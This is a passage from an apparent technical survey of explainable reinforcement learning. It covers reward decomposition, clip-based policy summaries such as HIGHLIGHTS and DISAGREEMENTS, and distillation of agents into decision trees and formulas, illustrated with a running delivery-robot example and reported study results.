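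In a Space Invaders example with $N = 40$, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. Rewards in these examples were either 0 or 1, so each expected reward was also the probability of receiving one. The agent was confident about rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its later predictions were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predictions for firing and waiting differed by an early gain and a later loss of similar size, then converged, so waiting would apparently just delay the same reward. Towers and colleagues compared the predicted totals with those of the original agents, but judged the predicted timing largely by whether it made sense for the game.

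*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and learns the step-by-step predictions separately. The method can split each step by reward type, so the 6 on the robot's second step would become 9 for delivery, −2 for damage and −1 for time. It can also predict the probability of an event, such as a spill.

A separate predictor is useful when the agent can't be retrained, but the agent doesn't use the predictions to choose its actions. They describe what those actions will lead to, which the agent itself may never have computed. The predictions also stop at a fixed horizon, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after the 40th can still account for up to two-thirds of the largest possible value.

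### When the reward has no ready-made parts

Reward decomposition is easy when the reward's code already adds up separate terms. If the code mixes them together, someone has to separate them. In TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues use a language model to do this. The model receives the code and a short description of the system, and returns a function with separate outputs and a list of names for them. A developer can check automatically that the outputs add up to the original reward, but it is harder to check whether the names are right.

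Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward can be split correctly in many ways. At the fork, delivery and damage both depend on whether the robot spills its load, so a designer could reasonably merge them into "outcome". The explanation would then be −3 for outcome and +4 for time, without showing that most of the −3 comes from damage. Some rewards have no useful split. For example, the explanation for an agent that gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise would have a single bar.

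Ruggeri and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Lin and others that avoids this problem. The user names outcomes of interest, which need not be rewards, such as pieces captured and pieces lost in a board game. One part of the network predicts these outcomes, and another learns to compute the Q-value from the predictions. The agent's choice therefore depends on the named outcomes, but the step from outcomes to Q-value is no longer a simple sum that people can check by eye, and it may need its own explanation.

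### Explaining trade-offs between objectives

Some agents never combine their rewards into one fixed total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the user gives the agent weights, such as 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for saving energy, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to them. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, ask which habits produce the resulting trade-off. Their method works on recorded behaviour instead of Q-values:

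1. Run the trained agent with one set of weights and cut its recorded runs into segments of 20 steps.
2. Group similar segments into clusters.
3. Train a smaller network to imitate the agent from all the segments.
4. Train further imitators, leaving out one cluster each time.
5. Compare how much each imitator earns on each objective.

If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers another, the behaviour in that cluster probably affects the trade-off between them. If both fall, the cluster may contain behaviour that helps with both, or the imitator may have had too little good data.

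The clearest result involves HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, with equal weights on speed and energy saving. Leaving out one cluster raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy score by 15%. In recordings of that cluster, the robot takes small, slow hops. Leaving out a cluster of long, fast strides had the opposite effect: speed fell by 29% and energy saving rose by 11%. (The paper's discussion gets the direction of the first result wrong, but its table and results section agree.)

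The explanations apply directly to the imitators, which can differ considerably from the agent. For Swimmer, another simulated robot, with most of the weight on saving energy, the imitator trained on all the data scored 36% higher on speed than the agent. This gap is larger than the effect of any cluster on the imitator's speed score, which was at most 28%, so it is hard to trust that those effects hold for the agent. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and the extra computation needed to train another network for every cluster. Their tables also don't report variation between training runs, so some of the smaller effects could be noise.

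### Where the estimates come from

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that reward decomposition is faithful in a way that saliency maps may not be, because it is part of how the agent decides. This is true of the final step, where the agent adds up the parts and picks the action with the largest total. But they trained their agents with HRA, so each bar shows what the agent could earn from one reward type if all its later actions served that type alone. The bars can therefore be poor forecasts of what will happen next, even though they determine the action.

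The link between the value parts and the action is weaker in actor–critic agents, which use a policy network to choose actions and another network to estimate values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to these agents to help diagnose problems in training. But usually only the policy network runs when such an agent acts, so the value parts describe the estimates that shaped the policy rather than the computation behind a particular action.

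The bars show the agent's estimates, which may be wrong even when the update rule is right and the agent acts on the sum. When the pipe leaks and there is no sign, the robot's bars for the short way are 9, −2 and −2, the same as on a dry day. The correct values are 5, −10 and −2. An operator would see a small, plausible risk of damage just before the robot takes a route with a 50% chance of a spill.

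The bars also don't identify which part of the camera image produced the estimate. When there is a sign at the fork, the large damage bar is equally consistent with a robot that detects water and one that detects signs. Towers and colleagues partly address this by making a separate saliency map for each predicted reward. In one Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward highlights the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gives more weight to the bricks. These maps still have the usual weaknesses of saliency maps.

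A mechanistic analysis of the value network could trace an estimate back through the layers to the features that produced it. Reward decomposition would make this easier, because a researcher could trace the damage estimate separately from the others. It would also allow a more precise test. If a pattern of activity in the robot's shared layers represents the sign, suppressing it while a sign stands at the fork should change the short way's damage value from −10 to −2 and its delivery value from 5 to 9, and leave its time value at −2. If the time value changed too, the pattern would have to carry more than the sign's information about spills, and a researcher who watched only which route the robot chose would miss this.

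The results might not apply to a robot trained on a single combined reward. Its network only has to output the total, so it may never compute separate values for delivery, damage and time.

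## Selecting examples of the agent's behaviour

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, but a manager deciding whether the delivery robot can run unsupervised wants to know how it behaves in general. The most direct way to find out is to watch it work. However, the robot spends most of its time driving along dry, empty corridors, and someone watching the recordings would probably stop paying attention before anything interesting happened. *Policy summarization* means choosing a few short clips from many episodes to give a viewer a good idea of how the agent acts. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, call the ability to present such a summary a key capability that AI-based systems lack.

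Anyone can watch a clip, but what a viewer comes to believe about the agent depends heavily on which clips they see.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments at which a wrong action would cost the agent most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its largest and smallest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A driver's choice at a motorway exit is important by this measure, because missing the exit means a long detour. A choice between two city streets that lead to the same place in about the same time is not. (VIPER, a method for fitting decision trees to agents, weights its training states in much the same way, as Milani and colleagues describe.)

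The algorithm builds the summary while the agent runs:

1. At each step, compute the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary still has room, add the state. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one in the summary, and drop that one.
3. Save the steps around the state as a clip, since a single frame means little without context.
4. Ignore the next stretch of states, so that clips don't overlap.

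In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran each agent 50 times and kept five clips of 40 steps, with 10 of those steps after the important state. They ignored the 50 states after each selection, so a more important state 30 steps after a selected one cannot get its own clip on that run and comes too late to appear in the selected state's clip.

For the robot, the importance scores are:

| State | Largest Q-value | Smallest Q-value | Importance |
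|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the stairwell | 8 | −21 | 29 |
| Fork, warning sign | 4 | −7 | 11 |
| Fork, no sign | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the summary can hold two clips, each short enough to show only one of these places. After a few runs, both clips would show the stairwell, because each new trip past it scores 29 and pushes out anything from the fork with a sign. Amir and Amir deal with this in a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. Another trip past the stairwell can then replace only the existing stairwell clip, so the other clip can show the fork.

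The manager would see the robot pass a stairwell safely and take the long way around a wet floor, and would probably conclude that it is cautious. But the summary omits the fork without a sign, where the robot accepts a 10% risk of a spill to save four steps. All its spills happen there as long as the signs are in place. The summary leaves this fork out because importance measures how much the choice of action matters, not how much risk remains after the best choice. The diversity rule doesn't help, since the two forks look alike and the one with a sign has an importance of 11, compared with 1 for the one without.

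### Problems with the importance score

The score also depends on actions the agent would never take. If the robot had a button that dropped its load, worth −21 everywhere, the importance of the fork without a sign would rise to 5 + 21 = 26 and that of the fork with a sign to 4 + 21 = 25. The manager would then see a different fork, even though the robot never presses the button. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the number of actions. For their Pac-Man agents, Septon and colleagues, who displayed reward bars beside HIGHLIGHTS states, used a later version of the measure that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. This version would restore the robot's original scores of 29, 11 and 1.

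A more serious problem is that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. When the pipe leaks and there is no sign, the robot's network still outputs 5 and 4, so the importance is 1. The correct values, −7 and 4, would give an importance of 11. Even if the recordings included a leak, HIGHLIGHTS would rank the robot's worst mistake among the least important moments. Amir and Amir note that poor agents may fail to recognize the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

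### Can viewers pick the better player?

To test their summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Each participant saw every type of summary.

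In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times higher than with five random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of 400- and 2,000-episode agents. The first five clips were most misleading for the 200- and 2,000-episode agents, which should have been the easiest pair, apparently because the better agent took more risks early on.

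The second experiment, with 48 people, tested the diversity rule. The rule raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the hardest pair, the 200- and 400-episode agents, and made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Participants often mentioned that the diverse summary showed the weaker agent being eaten.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers can't tell whether a summary is sufficient, because they don't know what it leaves out. Ranking players by skill is also a fairly easy test that someone could pass without being able to predict what either player will do next.

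### Choosing clips from which a viewer can work out the policy

If prediction is the goal, one can choose clips for what a viewer could learn from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

$$\max_{T} \; \rho\bigl(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi^*\bigr) \quad \text{such that} \quad |T| = k.$$

Here $T$ is the summary of $k$ state-action pairs, and $M$ is a model of how the viewer reasons. $\hat\pi(T, M)$ is the policy such a viewer would infer from the summary, and $\rho$ measures how similar that policy is to the agent's policy $\pi^*$.

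They consider two models of the viewer. In *imitation learning*, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar states the viewer has seen. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the viewer works out which rewards would make the observed actions best, then plans as the agent would. Huang and others had already used this second model for summaries in 2017.

The two models lead to different choices of clips. For example, a viewer might use inverse reinforcement learning, know the spill risks and want to find $D$, the difference in value between a delivery and damage, measured in steps. The true value of $D$ is 30.

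- At the fork with a sign, the robot takes four extra steps to avoid a 50% risk, so $0.5D \ge 4$ and $D$ is at least 8.
- At the fork without a sign, it does not take four extra steps to avoid a 10% risk, so $0.1D \le 4$ and $D$ is at most 40.
- Beside the stairwell, it takes two steps to a delivery instead of one step to a fall, so $D$ is at least 1.

The stairwell clip adds nothing to what the fork with a sign already shows, so the best two clips for this viewer are the two forks, even though HIGHLIGHTS ranks the stairwell clip highest. A viewer who imitates would still need the stairwell clip, because they would have no other way to tell what the robot does there.

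Lage and colleagues ran simulations with a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a model of HIV treatment. They found that summaries generally worked best when the simulated viewer reasoned in the way the summary assumed. They then selected summaries and test states that showed this pattern clearly. On those states, viewers correctly predicted 67% to 100% of the agent's actions with a matching summary, but only 11% to 33% with a mismatched one.

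Matching helped people less consistently. Lage and colleagues gave each of 147 participants one summary and asked them to predict the agent's actions in nine new states. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described reasoning by imitation. People who saw the imitation summary correctly predicted 45% of the actions, compared with 33% for people who saw the other summary and 25% for guessing. In the grid world, the figures were 38% and 37%, with guessing at 20%.

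The viewer's reasoning made a larger difference in the grid world. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, while the 11 who described imitation were right 27% of the time. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours of the tiles mattered. Lage and colleagues used only one summary of each type per task, so the HIV result may partly reflect those particular summaries.

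### Comparing two agents

Suppose the manager can also buy a second robot, trained with a penalty of −40 for damage instead of −20. For this robot, the short way over a dry floor is worth 3, so it takes the long way, which is worth 4. Its importance scores are 49 at the stairwell, 21 at the fork with a sign and 1 at the fork without one. These states rank in the same order as for the first robot, and both robots take the same actions in the top two. Their two-clip summaries would therefore look identical, even though the first robot takes a risk on nearly every trip and the second never does.

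Amitai and Amir (2022) solve this problem in *I Don't Think So* with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS. One agent acts while the program checks which action the other would choose in each state. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up. The program then returns to the first agent's path and continues to the next disagreement. The agents later swap roles, because the leading agent determines which states they reach.

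Many disagreements are trivial, such as passing a car on the left or the right. Amitai and Amir therefore rank them by where they lead:

$$\text{importance} = \bigl|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\bigr|$$

The states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are where the two agents end up after the same number of steps. $V$ is the sum of both agents' value estimates, which are first rescaled to be comparable. The score is high when both agents' estimates are high for one end state and low for the other. The two robots disagree only at the fork without a sign, so the summary would include it.

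In a study, each of 74 participants saw either DISAGREEMENTS summaries or separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of agents playing the arcade game Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS were significantly better at choosing the stronger agent in each of the three pairs. With HIGHLIGHTS, many thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because of a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. But DISAGREEMENTS also shows both agents on the same screen, so some of the benefit may come from the layout.

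A second study asked 45 people which traits, such as speed or keeping a distance, dominated in agents driving on a motorway. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one of two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

### Letting the user ask for clips

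So far, an algorithm has decided what is worth seeing. In Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, the user decides, by describing how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. One query for a driving agent asks for clips that begin in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the agent no longer behind a car at some point:

$$(\text{lane 1} \land \text{behind}) \;\land\; F\,\neg\text{behind} \;\land\; F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

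This is a formula in temporal logic, where $F$ means "eventually" and $G$ means "always from then on". Users choose from drop-down menus and the system writes the formula, which they never see. The system searches a library of recorded runs for matching stretches. It needs no Q-values or reward function, so it also works for agents whose internals are inaccessible.

Amitai and colleagues adopted menus after pilot studies in which people typed questions freely. Many of those questions were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can jump longer". An expert has to define the menu items, which limit what people can ask, although the Frogger version still allows more than 10 billion queries.

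Amitai and colleagues report that people without a background in logic could understand and write queries. In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in agents when they used ASQ-IT than when they used a fixed summary. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and tested them with further queries.

The manager could ask for clips that start at a fork without a sign and end in a spill, and would find the risk that HIGHLIGHTS omits. If the expert thought to put "wet floor" in the menu, the manager could also search for a wet floor without a sign. That search would find nothing in the training runs, but the manager would at least learn that nobody has recorded the robot in that situation.

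### Summaries in words

Viewers of clips have to find the patterns themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model to find them instead. They ran each of seven agents for 50 episodes in simple grid worlds, used a rule-based program to translate every observation and action into text, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize the text. Its summary described one agent, which could see only the nearest cells, as moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning, always keeping to the right-hand wall.

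To check the language model's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the model's points. All three experts who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Checking would happen inside the agent, and the language model had only a record of the agent's observations and actions.

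A study with 192 people compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text, and it got higher ratings on every measure, including accuracy. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any agent, although readers of the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent.

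Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent turned unexpected corners, but these explanations could not have been reliable because the record did not include the reasons. A newer language model would probably describe the behaviour more accurately, but its explanations would still be guesses.

### Teaching with mistakes

Viewers may also learn more if they do more than watch the clips. School pupils sometimes remember a method better after correcting someone else's wrong answer. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether this approach helps people learn how two simulated robots behave. All participants watched the same correct demonstrations and took practice tests in between. One group predicted the robot's path, another also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it.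 The wrong paths were based on common mistakes in an earlier study.

Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test about a day later. None of the six hypotheses was supported, including those about accuracy, retention and effort. According to the thesis's abstract, the new exercises improved retention. The averages point that way, but the differences were not significant ($p$ = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for the cost of errors). With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

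Most participants who explained their answers talked about rewards and costs, which is consistent with inverse reinforcement learning. In the HIV task of Lage and colleagues, most described imitation instead. A plausible reason is that people can guess the goal of a robot on a grid, but not the goal of a drug policy that acts on six unfamiliar blood measures.

### What clips cannot show

A clip can only show a state the agent has visited. The robot's training never included a wet floor without a sign, so no rule for choosing clips could reveal what the robot would do there. Someone could stage and record that situation, but they would first have to think of it.

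Clips also don't show why the agent took an action. A robot that detected water instead of signs would produce the same training clips. Inverse reinforcement learning adds to this problem because it assumes that the agent chooses actions that earn high reward. A viewer who correctly inferred that the robot is rewarded for avoiding spills would wrongly predict that it takes the long way when the pipe leaks.

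Internal analysis can go beyond the recorded runs. For example, suppressing the network's pattern for "sign" would expose the shortcut without waiting for a leak. But someone has to suspect the sign before running this test, and every clip from training gives them just as much reason to suspect the water.

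## Distilling the network into a decision tree or a program

People who watch clips of the delivery robot have to infer its rule. *Distillation* instead produces a written rule by training a surrogate to imitate the trained network. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no questions about the state ("Is there a sign?") leads to a *leaf* that specifies an action. Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule, so a tree with eight leaves has eight rules.

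Some researchers distill a network into a decision tree to describe what the network does. Others want to run the tree in place of the network, because people can check and edit a tree. A tree can be an excellent replacement and still describe the network poorly, though researchers often treat the two goals as the same.

### Why a plain copy drifts

A decision tree fitted only to recordings of the network's behavior may match the network's action in nearly every recorded state and still perform badly when it controls the agent.

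Suppose the network keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor, and a tree copies its steering correctly 99% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance that the tree makes no mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A mistake moves the robot closer to the wall. The network never steered it there, so the recordings don't show how to steer back. The 1% error rate no longer applies, and each mistake makes the next one more likely.

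DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects this by collecting data in the states the copy reaches. The researcher lets the current tree control the agent, looks up what the network would do in each state the tree reached, adds these labelled states to the earlier data, and fits a new tree. After one round, the data include positions near the wall, labelled with the network's correction. This requires more access than plain copying, because the researcher needs the network itself to label new states and a simulator or other safe place for the tree to make mistakes.

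### How VIPER weights mistakes

DAgger counts every mistake equally, so a tree may spend as many questions on choices that hardly matter as on choices that decide the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this makes the trees much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the network's Q-values:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
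2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from all of this data, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight $w(s)$.
5. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
6. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

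The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the network chooses the actions. The weight is therefore the most that one wrong action could cost. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, it equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. If the network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q-values.

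The cost of a mistake is $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the action the tree takes. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these costs over the states the tree visits equals the return it gives up compared with the network. VIPER instead weights each state by the cost of the worst action there, because an ordinary tree-learning algorithm can weight states differently but treats all wrong actions in a state alike. Their performance guarantee covers a version of the method with a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so for trees the method is a heuristic.

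For the delivery robot, suppose the data contain three states, all visited equally often:

| State | Network's action | Weight | Share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, no sign | short way | 1 | 2% |
| Fork, warning sign | long way | 11 | 27% |
| Beside the stairwell | forward | 29 | 71% |

Suppose also that the tree may have only two leaves. The stairwell needs its own leaf because neither route exists there, so the other leaf has to cover both forks. If that leaf contains "long way", the tree disagrees with the network at the fork that has no sign, and if it contains "short way", the tree disagrees at the fork that has one. Either tree is wrong in one state out of three, so DAgger does not favor either tree. In VIPER's training set, the fork with a sign appears 11 times as often as the fork without one, so VIPER picks "long way". The resulting tree loses 1 point at the fork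 without a sign, whereas "short way" would lose 11 at the fork with a sign.

The worst-case weight can also be misleading. If the robot had the load-dropping button from the HIGHLIGHTS example, the fork without a sign would have a weight of 26 and the fork with one a weight of 25. VIPER would then favour "short way", which loses 11 points, because of a button that neither the network nor the tree ever presses. With weights this close, random sampling would probably produce the better tree in some rounds, and the final comparison of returns would then select it.

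### A good replacement can be a bad description

VIPER's two-leaf tree goes forward at the stairwell and otherwise takes the long way. It is a very good replacement for the network, since it loses only 1 point, in one of the three states, and never spills anything. With the leaking pipe, the tree takes the long way, worth 4, while the network takes the short way, worth −7.

However, the tree misdescribes the behaviour a manager most needs to know about. The robot takes the short way whenever there is no sign, with a 10% chance of a spill each time. Someone who relied on the tree to understand the robot would conclude that it never takes this risk. The tree's fidelity is 67% on the visited states but about 98% on VIPER's resampled training set, where the fork without a sign hardly appears, so reporting only the second figure would hide the problem.

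With a third leaf, the tree could split on the sign and would match the robot in all three states. It would then describe the robot more accurately than the two-leaf tree does, but it would be a worse replacement for the robot because it would also repeat the robot's mistake when the pipe leaks.

Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case. A large reward lies just off the left part of a corridor, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right-hand end. The best policy goes left and then turns off to collect the large reward. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns almost the maximum, even though it matches the best policy only in the last state. A policy with much higher fidelity can therefore earn far less reward.

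The right test states also depend on whether the goal is to replace the network or describe it. A replacement has to work in the states it reaches itself, whereas a description has to be right in the states the network reaches. Most of VIPER's rounds collect states the trees reach, which suits a replacement.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, say they measure how well their trees perform because they intend to deploy the trees instead of the networks. They extend VIPER to teams of agents, where one agent's correct action may be useless if its teammates get theirs wrong. Their algorithm grows all the trees together and drops training states in which too few of the trees would act as the networks do. In three simulated environments, these trees coordinated better than trees trained separately, but they do not necessarily explain the networks any better.

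### Proofs about Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In their Atari Pong experiment, the teacher was a DQN that played from screen images. The tree instead received numbers extracted from the images: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of the paddle. Both achieved the perfect score of 21. These are the smallest trees that reached a given score, counting questions and leaves together:

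| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are far smaller, but gaining the last point still takes more than 600 additional nodes. A patient person could follow the 127-node tree, but not the 769-node one.

For the 769-node tree, the researchers calculated how far the input numbers could change before the tree chose a different action. This is easy because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states, so a program only has to find the nearest region with a different action. The calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool that verifies neural networks, was run on a separate network that took the same numbers as input. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The result shows that the tree's choice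 is stable near those five states, but it doesn't show whether the choice is good.

Proving that a tree never loses requires a model of how the game works. The researchers had none for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in every test. A solver then found that the tree could lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses from the starting states they considered. A slightly longer paddle also solved the problem.

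The original network did not have this fault, although it may have had others. Perfect test scores had not shown that the tree was correct, and a proof about the tree does not apply to the network it was distilled from.

In cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, a tree with one question and two leaves was enough for a perfect score. The solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor the network met the stronger requirement that the system always settle into the upright position. The reward had required only that the pole not fall. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to copy a different teacher, a classical controller with a stability guarantee.

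A tree can also perform well and still be too big to read. For HalfCheetah, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. It might be possible to verify properties of such a tree, but nobody could use it as an explanation.

### Trees that maximize return directly

A small tree may be unable to copy a complicated policy, and trying to do so can waste its few leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows this with FrozenLake, in which an agent tries to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. On a 12 × 12 grid, VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to steer in an area on the right that the teacher often visits but the tree never reaches, so it had too few to avoid the holes on the left. Such states can enter VIPER's data in the first round, when the teacher is in control, and they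 stay there.

Vos and Verwer's own method, OMDT, doesn't use a teacher. It searches all trees of a given size for the one with the highest return. The search uses a variable $x_{s,a}$ for how often, after discounting, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,R(s,a) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a)$ is the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ after action $a$. The constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Further constraints set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree sends state $s$ to a leaf with action $a$. A general-purpose solver then improves the tree step by step. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

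For the robot, OMDT would choose the same two-leaf tree as VIPER, because the long way is worth an average of 4 over the two forks and the short way −1. The two methods differ on harder tasks. Vos and Verwer compared trees with at most seven questions on 13 small tasks, using a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible policy. After two hours, OMDT had beaten VIPER on eight tasks, tied on three and lost on two. It scored 0.68 against VIPER's 0.19 on the large FrozenLake grid, but 0.43 against 0.80 on tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states. OMDT proved its tree optimal on seven of the 13 tasks.

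In eight of the 13 tasks, the small, readable trees earned nearly as much return as the best possible policy of any kind. An exact description of a policy can be much larger than an equally good replacement. In a navigation task, the tool dtcontrol needed 68 questions to copy the optimal policy exactly, whereas OMDT needed seven to earn the same return.

OMDT requires a complete list of the states, rewards and transition probabilities, and its largest test had 2,424 states. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) try to speed up the search. Their algorithm holds the current estimate of each state's value fixed, finds the best tree for those values, recalculates the values for the new tree, and repeats. With the values fixed, the search only has to branch over the tree's questions and leaves, not over a separate set of choices for every state.

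The tests covered nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, and each method had an hour. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it beat the full hour of OMDT on five tasks, tied on one and did worse on three. On one network-protocol task the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64, but on a pursuit game it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Some of the percentage gains in the paper are small in absolute terms. A reported improvement of 506%, for example, is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003 on a scale where 1 is optimal.

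OMDT and SPOT are readable-by-design methods. They do not explain an existing agent, since there is no network for the tree to describe. Their results suggest that when the task is small enough, someone who only wants a good readable policy may do better without a network.

### Pruned trees and regional formulas

Another way to get a small tree is to grow a large one and prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copy trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their best method then counts how often each node is used, removes a batch of the least used nodes, and runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return is too low, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately.

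They call this check a non-inferiority test, a term from drug trials, but it only compares average return with a threshold and involves no statistical test. The threshold moves as pruning continues. Suppose the original return is 200, each step may lose up to 5% of the current return, and the return must never fall below 80% of the original. The first smaller tree must score at least 190. If it scores 191, the next must score at least about 181, and the requirement can eventually fall to 160.

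In a lunar landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, one with 126 leaves scored 164, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. The 32-leaf tree is unlikely to be really better than the 126-leaf tree. The standard deviations range from 91 to 150, so without many test episodes a tree could pass or fail the threshold by luck.

Pruning by use could also remove the rules that matter most for safety. Suppose a tree for the robot has a rule to take the long way around water that has no sign, and the robot meets such water on one trip in 200. Without the rule, the tree would lose 11 points on those trips, or about 0.06 points per trip on average, so a 5% tolerance would easily allow the rule to be pruned.

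The initial tree can earn less or more return than its teacher, depending on the task. In cart-pole, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree scored 488 and its teacher 500. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the teacher 3,917. In one version of the lunar landing task, the tree scored 233 and the teacher 149. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher had overfitted. A tree that scores so much higher than its teacher must act differently in states that affect the score, so it can't be an accurate description of the teacher in those states.

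Walking tasks are difficult for decision trees partly because the actions are continuous. A leaf that outputs one fixed action can't represent a rule like "push harder the further you lean". *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses linear formulas instead. It places reference points among the possible states, and the formula of the nearest point determines the action in each state. This divides the states into regions called Voronoi cells. The algorithm starts with one region, fits a formula to the teacher network's actions there, and adds new points where the teacher's value network gives the formula's actions a low value.

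For a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one run produced three regions. The formula for the region around the valley floor is

$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567,$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ is velocity and $F$ is the force on the car. At $x = -0.5$, the formula gives a force of −0.64 when the car is standing still and 0.55 when it is moving right at 0.03. The car therefore backs up the left slope first and accelerates to the right once it is rolling that way. Near the top of the right-hand slope, the force is always 1.

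The number of regions increases quickly with the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Network's return | Formulas' return | Average number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 |

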